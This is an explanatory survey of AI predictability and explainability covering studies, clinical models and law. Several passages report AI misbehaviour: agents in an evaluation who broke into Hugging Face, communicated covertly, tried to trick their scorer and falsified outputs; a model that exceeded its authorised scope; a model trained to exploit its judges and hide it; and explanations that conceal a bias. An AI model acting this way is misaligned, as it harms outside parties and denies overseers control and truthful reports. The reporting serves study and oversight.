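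Across all 200 people, how well they felt they could predict the classifier had almost no correlation (0.05) with how accurately they predicted it. But in a more flexible statistical model that accounted for trust and other factors, people who felt more able to predict the classifier were moderately better at it, and people who trusted it more were worse at predicting it.

The study doesn't establish that explanations give people a false sense of predictability. The main difference was between heatmaps and bar charts of the same numbers, and Schuff and colleagues say they can't tell whether the heatmaps raised that sense or the bar charts lowered it. Neither format showed whether a word pushed the label towards positive or negative. An observer would want to know this when a dictionary scores words differently from how she would, so explanations that included it might have improved accuracy.

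The groups were also small. Scores varied enough that a comparison between two groups of 25 has a margin of error of about half a point on the seven-point scale, so a slight drop in the feeling could have gone undetected. Still, accuracy fell clearly in groups of the same size, and a feeling that tracked accuracy well should have fallen too.

Schuff and colleagues suggest that participants relied on their own reading of each review and mistook it for knowledge of the classifier. This would explain why people judged their abilities more sensibly in the first study, where they had no prior opinions about whether an orange square was an A or a B. If this is right, the problem could be worse with language models, because users already have opinions about many of the questions they ask. The study did not test this, since its classifier only adds up word scores.

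### Language models' explanations of themselves

A language model can explain its own answer in ordinary language, often after writing out its reasoning step by step. The writing may be fluent and still leave out what produced the answer. Researchers such as Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested for this with hidden cues. For instance, a tester might add a remark to a multiple-choice question saying that a professor favours option B. If the model switches from A to B and never mentions the professor, its written reasoning has omitted what changed the answer.

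*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that these tests are becoming less informative because newer models are less likely to follow the cues. If a model ignores the professor, testers have nothing to check and don't learn whether its reasoning on other questions is faithful. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it lacked a viable dedicated test of whether a model's reasoning is faithful.

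Mayne and colleagues used counterfactual simulation instead, with language models as the observers. Their procedure has three steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. Five observer models predict its answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it.
3. The first model answers the question about the similar patient, which shows which predictions were right.

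The similar patients came from real medical records and differed from the originals in at most two features. Together with data on income, employment, bank marketing and moral dilemmas, this gave 7,000 pairs of questions. If a₀ is the observers' accuracy without explanations and a₁ their accuracy with them, the measure is

normalised gain = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀).

If explanations raise observers' accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of the errors, so the normalised gain is 10/30, or 33%. The gain is divided by 1 − a₀, the error rate without explanations, because an observer who is already right 95% of the time can improve by at most 5 percentage points.

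Explanations helped observers predict all 18 models in the study, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. The results were similar when observers read a model's step-by-step reasoning instead of the explanation it wrote for users. The average gain varied by subject, from 43% for diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas.

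Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because language models don't always answer the same question the same way. For Qwen3-32B, an observer that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have had a normalised gain of 78%, compared with the actual 36%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

In 6% to 15% of cases, an explanation misled all five observers. In one example, GPT-5.2 considered a car that would kill four men if it kept going and four women if it swerved. The model chose to keep going and explained that it should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The second choice contradicts the stated principle, but both choices are consistent with a preference for saving the women.

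That example, which suggests a model concealing a bias, was not typical. When the task was to predict income, misleading explanations were more common if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most failures arise because it is difficult to describe how the model weighs relevant facts. This seems a fair reading of the averages, though a lender or an employer would need to look for exceptions.

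### Whether useful explanations are faithful

Mayne and colleagues treat improved prediction as a sign that an explanation is faithful, but an explanation can help an observer predict outputs without identifying what produced them, as Rudin's example of rearrest predictions shows. If a loan model relies on postcode but generates an explanation based on income, that explanation will still improve predictions wherever rich and poor people live in different postcodes. Comparing two applicants with different incomes and the same postcode would reveal the error, but a test might contain few such pairs.

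To test whether models have information about themselves that other models lack, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The original explanations had a higher normalised gain in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The advantage held even when the outside model was stronger. The researchers take this as evidence that models have privileged access to information about how they decide.

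Models' own explanations consistently helped observers more than outsiders' explanations did, but the difference was small. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with outsiders' explanations, or nearly nine-tenths as much. For the other four families, the share was even higher. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another model could supply by giving good reasons for the same answer. An outsider that has no information about a model's workings can't be reporting them, except by coincidence or because the two models reason alike.

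The models in the study had no obvious motive to misreport their reasons, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether a model trying to hide its reasoning would give equally useful explanations. They add that their measure is an average, which may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. A high score could give an auditor reason to read a model's explanations, but treating them as a complete account would be risky.

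### When the observers are people

Language models can quickly compare a long explanation with a new question, but people may get less from the same text. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested both people and language models as observers, using yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge. An observer saw a model's answer to a question such as "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and had to predict the model's answer to a variation, such as one about a sports car.

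Hong and Roth had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers, first without its explanation and then with it. The participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. On the 700 follow-up questions, that is about 14 more correct predictions, which could easily be chance. Hong and Roth describe the gain as measurable but say their sample was too small to detect small effects reliably.

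Explanations helped most when they contained a rule that also applied to the new question. One participant read that certain programmes provide free or cheap school lunches to eligible students, and used this to predict the model's answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Explanations helped less when the new question changed a condition that the explanation had left out. Sometimes a persuasive detail turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs in an explanation, and assumed that the model would call police work dangerous.

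Language models gained much more from the explanations than people did. On average, accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points for a weaker observer model and 15 for a stronger one. These figures aren't directly comparable with the human results because the models could decline to guess, so a model that declined less often after reading an explanation could score higher even if its guesses were no better. But on the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. The benefits that Mayne and colleagues found with observer models may therefore be considerably larger than a person would get.

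The increase in confidence matters most when someone has to decide whether to check an answer. If an explanation makes an unsure user confident but hardly more accurate, she may skip a check she still needs.

### Judging AI by what people find hard

Most people predict an AI system's behavior without any formal explanation, relying on what they already believe about the system. Zhou and colleagues say that people find current AI systems much harder to predict than other people. One likely reason is that human abilities follow a familiar order. Someone who can solve a differential equation can almost certainly add up a bill, so seeing the first ability is good evidence of the second.

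Human difficulty is only a loose guide to where language models fail. A 2024 study led by Lexin Zhou, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that models failed more often on tasks that people considered difficult, but no tasks were easy enough for users to rely on the models completely. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones. The economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux have argued that people project human difficulty onto AI, so those who see a system fail at something easy conclude too readily that it is bad at everything, and those who see it succeed at something hard expect too much of it.

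An invented example shows how much this habit can worsen predictions. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of tasks, whether or not people find them hard. A user expects a 99% chance of success on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones. If easy and hard tasks are equally common, her Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 she would get by forecasting 50% every time. Someone who had seen only the model's overall record and forecast 80% for every task would score 0.16.

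An explanation of one answer probably wouldn't correct her, because her mistake is about how success on one task relates to success on another. A table of the model's success rates on easy and hard tasks would show her that the rates are the same. A trained assessor has the same advantage as the table, since it learns from the model's own failures, which may not resemble a person's.

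## Deployed systems, incidents and surveys

An assessor learns from recorded failures, but some of the most important ones can be missing from hospital records because doctors give extra care to the patients they worry about most. In the 1990s, researchers nearly tested a model with this problem on real patients.

### The pneumonia model

The researchers wanted to estimate each pneumonia patient's chance of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models they trained. On one dataset, a network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors. But a set of readable rules learned from the same patients included the strange rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

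*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other patients. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment there lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the pattern to send asthmatics home would have denied them the care that was keeping them alive.

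Tests on held-out patients could not expose the problem, because those patients had received the same care. Suppose 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 25% would die at home. On the test records, a model that forecasts 5% for them has a Brier score of 0.0475. A model that forecasts 25%, the figure a doctor needs before sending someone home, scores 0.0875. The dangerous model gets the better, lower score, and more records of the same kind would only strengthen the result. Caruana (2022) makes the same point in a slide, noting that models score better on the test set when they learn such patterns.

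Whether the model is wrong depends on how it is used. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, notes that an insurer setting money aside for future care would want to keep the asthma pattern. The insurer is forecasting deaths under existing treatment, while the hospital is planning to change that treatment, as in David Cox's example of cutting the medical use of X-rays.

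The researchers knew several ways to correct a neural network's predictions for patients with asthma, but they chose logistic regression instead because they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the network had learned.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, using a newer kind of readable model. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

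log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

Each f is a curve that a doctor can look at, and a few extra terms combine two features, such as age and cancer. A contribution of +1 multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The table compares this model's AUROC with that of other models at predicting pneumonia deaths and, on a larger dataset, which patients return to hospital within 30 days.

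| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single features | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs of features | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost, which combines many simple models | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The readable model again learned that asthma lowers risk. It also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower risk, which the 1990s rules had not revealed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also did better because they received earlier and more aggressive care. They would remove or edit those terms if further investigation confirmed this.

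Readability helped here because someone who read the asthma rule knew enough to doubt it. The curves show correlations, and doctors have to work out what causes them. Deleting the asthma column and retraining wouldn't be a safe fix, because other features correlated with asthma could pick up the same pattern. A doctor can redraw the asthma term so that it raises risk, but the records contain too few asthmatics who went without intensive care to show by how much. Size also limits readability. The model for returning patients has more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues show only the few that matter most for each patient.

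### Readable models and validation

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models, and that these are not necessarily less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful features, she says, complex and simple models often perform about equally well. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by using the results to find and correct errors in the data.

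Rudin's main legal example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. According to Rudin, a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest equally well. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if staff have an independent 1% chance of mistyping each one, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. The score also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know this can't sensibly adjust for it.

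*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a proposed policy that would bar black boxes from decisions that deeply affect lives unless someone proves that no readable model is about as accurate. The paper predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, make such decisions. This seems right, because proving that no comparable readable model exists is much harder than failing to find one. In the 1990s, the researchers could have pointed to a 0.09 gap in AUROC between the neural network and logistic regression, but that wouldn't have ruled out a better readable model. The evidence for the policy is also weaker for images and free text, where "meaningful features" are harder to define.

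*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites a reply by Watson and colleagues, who say doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. London's analogy with drugs supports a similar view. But the pneumonia records could not show which model would give the best results once hospitals acted on it. A clinical trial could have shown that, but it would have risked sending some asthmatics home to die, whereas reading the rule revealed the danger before anyone was exposed to it.

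Readability doesn't replace validation, and Caruana and colleagues themselves say that models need validating before use. *No silver bullet* argues that even when researchers call a model interpretable, people often can't find a correct explanation without redundant parts just by inspecting it. A program has to compute the explanation, although this is fast for decision trees and lists. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance*, a study of children with torso injuries, considered only rules with fewer than ten steps, but still checked whether performance changed when the data were prepared differently.

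### Clinical models at new sites

Testing at another hospital can expose faults that tests at the first one miss. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a 2018 study of a network that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network did very well at first but much worse on outside data. It had been relying on traces of a particular X-ray machine, which an intensive care unit used mostly for high-risk patients. Other hospitals don't have that machine, so the cue was no use there. The same test might not have exposed the asthma pattern, because other hospitals probably also sent asthmatics to intensive care.

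A model in wide use can also perform worse than its developer reported. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an outside evaluation of a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, the medical records company that developed the system, had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The system raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, compared with 7% of all stays.

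Epic's system was a form of logistic regression, but its simple structure didn't guarantee that it would work. The model was also proprietary, so hospitals couldn't easily benefit from that simplicity. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis or of a timely warning. An AUROC alone can't separate these causes, but whatever the cause, a hospital deciding whether to act on the alerts needs a figure measured on its own patients.

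Researchers less often measure what explanations add to clinical work. Kraft and colleagues report that only about 5% of evaluations of explainable AI involve real users doing their usual tasks. Their own study of eight sleep clinicians is one of these. Clinicians who used AI, with or without explanations, did better than unaided clinicians and disagreed with each other less. However, the researchers judged the clinicians against the same clinical standard used to train the AI, which favours anyone who follows its suggestions. Clinicians also took longer with transparent assistance than with opaque assistance. Eight clinicians are too few to show whether the extra time would be worthwhile across a hospital.

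### Explaining the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws, and they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from each other, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

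The first explanation, which Fortune (2026) reported in July, was that the agents were trying to get the test's answers. METR revised this in August, concluding that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, a fault that the benchmark's creators estimate affects 30–40% of its target programs. The agents had already found a way to produce passing answers, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

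The two explanations point to different remedies. Hiding the answers more carefully would help if the agents were looking for them, but not if they already had them. METR's account suggests removing impossible tasks, among other changes. On METR's account, the attack would also have been hard to foresee even for someone who knew exactly how the scorer worked, because the agents' reason for investigating it came from their mistaken belief.

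METR's evidence for this account is good but incomplete. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists learning about the scorer as the most common reason agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack. Such reasoning may be unfaithful, as in the experiments with hidden cues. The messages are stronger evidence, because other agents acted on them and they led to whole projects.

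The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and six days on OpenAI's premises, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. That model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 7% of the transcripts contained outputs that agents had deliberately falsified, though all the examples the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

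The agents' motive doesn't explain why they were so willing to attack another company to pursue it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's own report offers a partial answer. During training, agents had sometimes been rewarded after exploiting their environment in unintended ways, which may have reinforced the behaviour. METR did not examine those earlier incidents because they were outside the agreed scope. The Decoder reports that METR's proposals for future investigations include checking whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause.

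### Whether anyone could have predicted it

One of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the attack surprised her, but parts of it had precedents. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI found the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. In May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of unauthorised internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity, and staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI now says some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

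In early July, OpenAI paused several evaluations, worked on the security flaw and wiped the message board. It approved a restart on July 7, and by the next day agents were communicating again. OpenAI had changed the conditions that made the earlier messages possible, but the agents still tended to look for help with cheating.

By then, it would have been reasonable to forecast more unauthorised communication. A break-in at an outside company was harder to forecast, and the warning signs are easy to overrate in hindsight. Their value depends on how often similar signs appeared without serious consequences. If one alert in 100 preceded a break-in, stopping after every alert would cause 99 unnecessary stops for each break-in prevented. OpenAI might still have considered that worthwhile, given what the agents could do.

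### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI acted on a forecast about a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before release. In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned public release after internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI could decide that releasing the model was too risky without knowing why it exceeded its scope.

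Because of the decision, nobody can check the forecast against public use. OpenAI won't observe what this version would have done for ordinary customers, just as a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. The tests may have been harsher than ordinary use, or they may have missed worse behaviour. To judge the decision, an outsider would want to know how many runs there were, how often the model exceeded its scope and what it did when that happened.

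Engineers also can't learn from the finding how to correct the model. They could retrain it until it passes, but without knowing the cause, they would struggle to tell whether they had removed the behaviour or only made it rarer under test. Forecasts that depend on running a model can also come too late to protect people outside the company. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, and Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed models hacking real systems during pre-release testing.

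### What people say they want

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK. In the first, 170 people rated how important it was for AI to be explainable, "even if it performs accurately", in each of twenty uses. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising photographs. Representative samples from each country gave average ratings of about 3.7 across all uses.

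People wanted explanations more when a decision had serious consequences or when the AI allocated something scarce, such as vaccines in a shortage. The system's accuracy made little difference. Even when the system was right 90% of the time, people's average rating of how much they wanted an explanation stayed well above the middle of the scale.

The results changed when people had to trade accuracy against explainability. In two further studies, participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one with the opposite qualities. On average they preferred accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, the same conditions in which people had valued explanations most. Opinions varied widely, though, and in the larger study, with 1,344 people, the average was only about a quarter of a standard deviation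 from indifference.

The ends of the slider were also unrealistic. Few people would want a parole system that is never accurate, however explainable it is, and real choices usually involve differences in accuracy of a few percentage points. Nussberger and colleagues add that they mentioned mistakes when defining accuracy, which may have made accuracy more attractive.

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two UK citizens' juries, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors compared three AI systems with different levels of accuracy and explainability in four settings. They favoured accuracy in the two healthcare settings. In the other two, they valued explainability at least as much as accuracy, partly because explanations could help people learn and improve their prospects. Thirty-six jurors can't represent a country, but they had much more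 time to think than survey respondents do. Their answers suggest that how much people value explainability depends on the kind of decision as well as its stakes.

People's stated preferences may also differ from what helps them most. In a study by Kraft and colleagues, most of the eight sleep clinicians preferred to have AI assistance from the start, which was faster, but the clinicians counted events more accurately when they used it to check finished work. Seven said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

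Neither Nussberger and colleagues' slider nor the juries' comparison measures how much people value predictability. A system that succeeds less often can be the better one if an assessor identifies its likely failures, as with the choice between two self-driving cars. Someone who chose the more accurate of two diagnostic systems might well change her mind if she were told in the survey that the other would refer most of the cases it was likely to get wrong to a doctor.

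## What laws, standards and assurance practice ask for

A hospital can choose a diagnostic system that refers its hardest cases to a doctor, but its patients rarely have a say in the choice. Laws and standards set out what the makers and users of such systems must show on patients' behalf. Zhou and colleagues argue that predictability should come first because it is an "essential precondition" for trust, liability, control, alignment and safety. That means none of the five is possible without predictability, but most of their examples show only that predictability helps.

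### Testing the five-goals argument

Zhou and colleagues say that passengers will trust a self-driving car because they can tell from the weather and the road whether it will arrive safely, not because they understand its software. They support this with a definition of trust from the European Commission's expert group on AI. The fuller version quoted in Wood's *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) lists predictability as one of four beliefs, alongside benevolence, competence and integrity, and doesn't make it the basis of the others. Under the definition, "trust" can also mean simply a willingness to depend on someone in a risky situation.

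Wood criticises the expert group for adopting this definition with almost no analysis. He prefers Malle and Ullman's distinction between performance trust (is the system capable and reliable?) and moral trust (is it sincere and ethical?). For example, a targeting system could reliably find and hit enemy vehicles without accounting for nearby civilians. A system that strikes less reliably because its designers built in restraint might deserve more moral trust.

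Zhou and colleagues could fairly reply that civilian deaths are a measurable outcome too, so an assessor could forecast them. But someone still has to decide that civilian deaths belong among the outcomes, and that decision can't come from a forecast.

For liability, they ask whether any available and diligent method could have predicted the harm, even if the designers did not. Negligence law works similarly. In the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy was badly burned when a lamp fell in and caused an explosion. The House of Lords held the employer liable because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. This reasoning suits an approach that forecasts outcomes and ignores the exact behaviour behind them.

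But a claimant must also show that the fault caused the harm. Suppose a firm sends out a car despite a forecast of a 30% chance of a crash in fog, and the car crashes because another driver runs a red light. The firm took an unreasonable risk, but the fog did not cause the crash. Investigators need an explanation of this particular crash to find that out.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of negligence. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link once the claimant shows that it is likely. This presumption partly makes up for the lack of an available explanation. Foreseeability still matters as a defence,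 because a manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

Zhou and colleagues use "control" to mean being able to stop a system, reject its decisions and correct its behaviour. They point out that a human driver who can't tell early enough when to take over may make things worse. This argument is convincing for a fast car but less so for slow work that is easy to undo. An editor can reject a language model's changes to an article without having predicted any of them. Prediction also doesn't provide control by itself, since passengers who know that a car will skid on ice may still have no brake.

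In their example for alignment, a user asks for the shortest way home after a heavy dinner, and the car takes a gentle detour because winding roads have made this user sick before. The car has failed if alignment means following instructions, but if it means serving the user's interests, the car must predict how the user will feel. Zhou and colleagues make a more careful claim in their preprint, that anticipating the user's wellbeing is necessary at least when alignment concerns desires, interests or values. A system can also be predictable and badly aligned, like a chatbot that agrees with everything its users say.

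Their argument is strongest for safety. An operator who refuses journeys when the estimated risk is high, or when the estimate is too uncertain, needs a good forecast. Engineers can also limit a delivery robot to walking pace, which makes most collisions less harmful without anyone predicting which journeys will include one. This still depends on the general prediction that slow collisions do little damage, so the claim about safety holds if "predictability" includes forecasts about whole classes of cases.

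### Contesting, repairing and finding hidden aims

Zhou and colleagues' list omits some goals that depend more on explanation than on predictability, such as contesting a decision. A loan applicant who could predict her refusal with certainty would be no better able to contest it, because she still wouldn't know which facts counted against her.

Repairing a system can also take more than an accurate forecast of its failures. An assessor may correctly predict that a delivery robot will get stuck at high kerbs without knowing whether the cause is a badly mounted camera, a weak motor or a shortage of kerbs in the training data. Each cause needs a different repair, but all three could produce the same delivery records.

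The third omitted goal is detecting aims that a system conceals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to seek high scores from the automated judges used in its training, including by exploiting their errors, and to avoid admitting this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not find it. This suggests that an auditor who can only ask questions is at a serious disadvantage, though the test was small, with one model and four teams. The experiment also doesn't show that looking inside the model would have been enough, because the successful teams searched the training data too.

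### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (2024) places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include many used in hiring, lending and policing, as well as safety components of regulated products. Four of the Act's articles relate most directly to predictability, explainability and interpretability.

| Article | What it requires | Aim it mostly serves |
|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | The supplier's instructions state the system's accuracy and the known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Where applicable, they also describe what the system can provide to help explain its output. | Predictability, with some explanation |
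| 14, human oversight | The people overseeing the system can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. | Predictability and explanation, as means of control |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | The system performs at an appropriate level throughout its life, and the supplier declares its accuracy. | Predictability of average performance |
| 86, right to explanation | An organisation that used the system in a decision explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision to the person affected. | Explanation |

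None of these articles requires an interpretable model in Rudin's sense. Article 13 requires enough transparency for an organisation using the system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. This will often mean knowing what a score implies for the decision, much as Broniatowski's driver knows to visit a mechanic when the warning light comes on.

The accuracy that Article 15 requires suppliers to declare also doesn't predict whether a system will be right in a particular case. Suppose one group makes up a tenth of the applicants to a hiring system, which judges 45% of that group correctly and 95% of everyone else. Its supplier could truthfully declare an accuracy of 90%. Article 13 reduces the problem by requiring suppliers to report performance on specific groups when appropriate. But they don't have to provide an assessor that flags individual applications the system may misjudge.

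Article 14 mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This concern is justified, because Hong and Roth found that explanations made people much more confident in their predictions but hardly more accurate. An overseer who receives explanations may need training in when to distrust them.

Article 86 covers only decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It excludes AI used in critical infrastructure and applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

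The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. It is less clear when people can first rely on Article 86, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties but applies only to high-risk systems.

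### Reasons for automated decisions

EU data protection law gives some people a right to an explanation. In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the customer said the credit company hadn't provided it.

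The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court handling the case, which decides how much the customer may see.

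The words "actually applied" in effect require faithfulness. A second model that imitates the first but relies on different facts, as in Rudin's example of rearrest predictions, would not obviously meet that requirement. Like Sokol and Flach, the Court doesn't accept a complete record of the calculations as an explanation.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Under the rule's official commentary, the reasons must be the factors actually scored, even if the applicant can't see what a factor has to do with creditworthiness. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may simply read "length of residence".

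In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the rule, told lenders that they must give accurate reasons even if their model is too complex to explain. The bureau has since changed its general approach to guidance, and it withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it applies whether or not the circular remains in effect.

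The European and American approaches can produce different explanations of the same refusal. Suppose a lender's model gives 2 points for every $1,000 of income, subtracts 30 for each missed payment, and requires 40 points for approval. An applicant with an income of $30,000 and one missed payment scores 30 and is refused. She would have passed with $5,000 more income, which is the kind of statement the Court suggested.

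The American commentary allows lenders to give as reasons the factors on which an applicant falls furthest below people who barely passed. If those people average 55 points for income and lose 15 for missed payments, this applicant is 5 points better on income and 15 worse on missed payments, so her notice would give missed payments as the reason. Both explanations are faithful to the model, but the first gives her a target, while the second points her to a record she might be able to correct.

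### Autonomous weapons

The AI Act doesn't apply to military systems. For weapons, Holland Michel separates predictability from understandability and asks what level of each is appropriate for a given use. A missile guided by an opaque network might hit the right kind of target in every trial. A simple heat-seeking missile is easy to understand, but its user may not be able to foresee which heat source will cross its path. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, which announced Holland Michel's study, says significant ambiguity remained about what the two terms mean and how to measure or enforce a threshold for either.

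The campaign group Article 36 argues that users who don't understand a weapon well enough will be less able to predict what it does. This is plausible if "understand" means knowing what triggers the weapon and where it might encounter something similar to those triggers. A commander can know both without following the network's calculations.

International law requires states to review new weapons before using them, and reviewers have to decide whether good test results are enough. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, worries that a system may reach the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, then apply the same logic with disastrous results. He says investigators can usually identify and understand a human error, but they may not find out what went wrong with an AI system in time, or at all.

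Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set thresholds that depend on a system's purpose and the consequences of failure. This seems more workable than banning every unexplained system. He also wants testers to have a complete list of what can make a system misperform, from hacking to deception by the AI. Compiling that list is much harder, since the most dangerous cause may be one that nobody has thought of.

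The experts negotiating on autonomous weapons at the United Nations have so far asked more for foreseeable effects than for explanations. Their December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit using such a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited". It would have states restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. In effect, these limits define a validity envelope for the weapon. The draft also says that a weapon must not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including through learning during use. Without that rule, a weapon in use might differ from the one that was tested.

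The same draft calls for testing, understandable controls and effective investigation of incidents. It doesn't require a weapon to record why it selected a target, though investigators would often need that record.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia, the United States and others pressed for changes. The December draft contains none of those four words, so they were presumably added later. Losing "predictability" matters less if states must still anticipate a weapon's effects, as existing humanitarian law arguably requires. Traceability is a greater loss, because a duty to anticipate effects doesn't produce evidence about an attack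 that has gone wrong.

The report's definition of an autonomous weapon also makes testing difficult. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari notes that earlier drafts described "functionally integrated" parts, while the final one refers only to a combination "operating together". In a network, the sensor that finds a target, the program that checks it and the weapon that fires may change from one attack to the next. Ten sensors, five programs and four launchers can form 200 different combinations, and a reviewer who tests each part separately hasn't tested those combinations.

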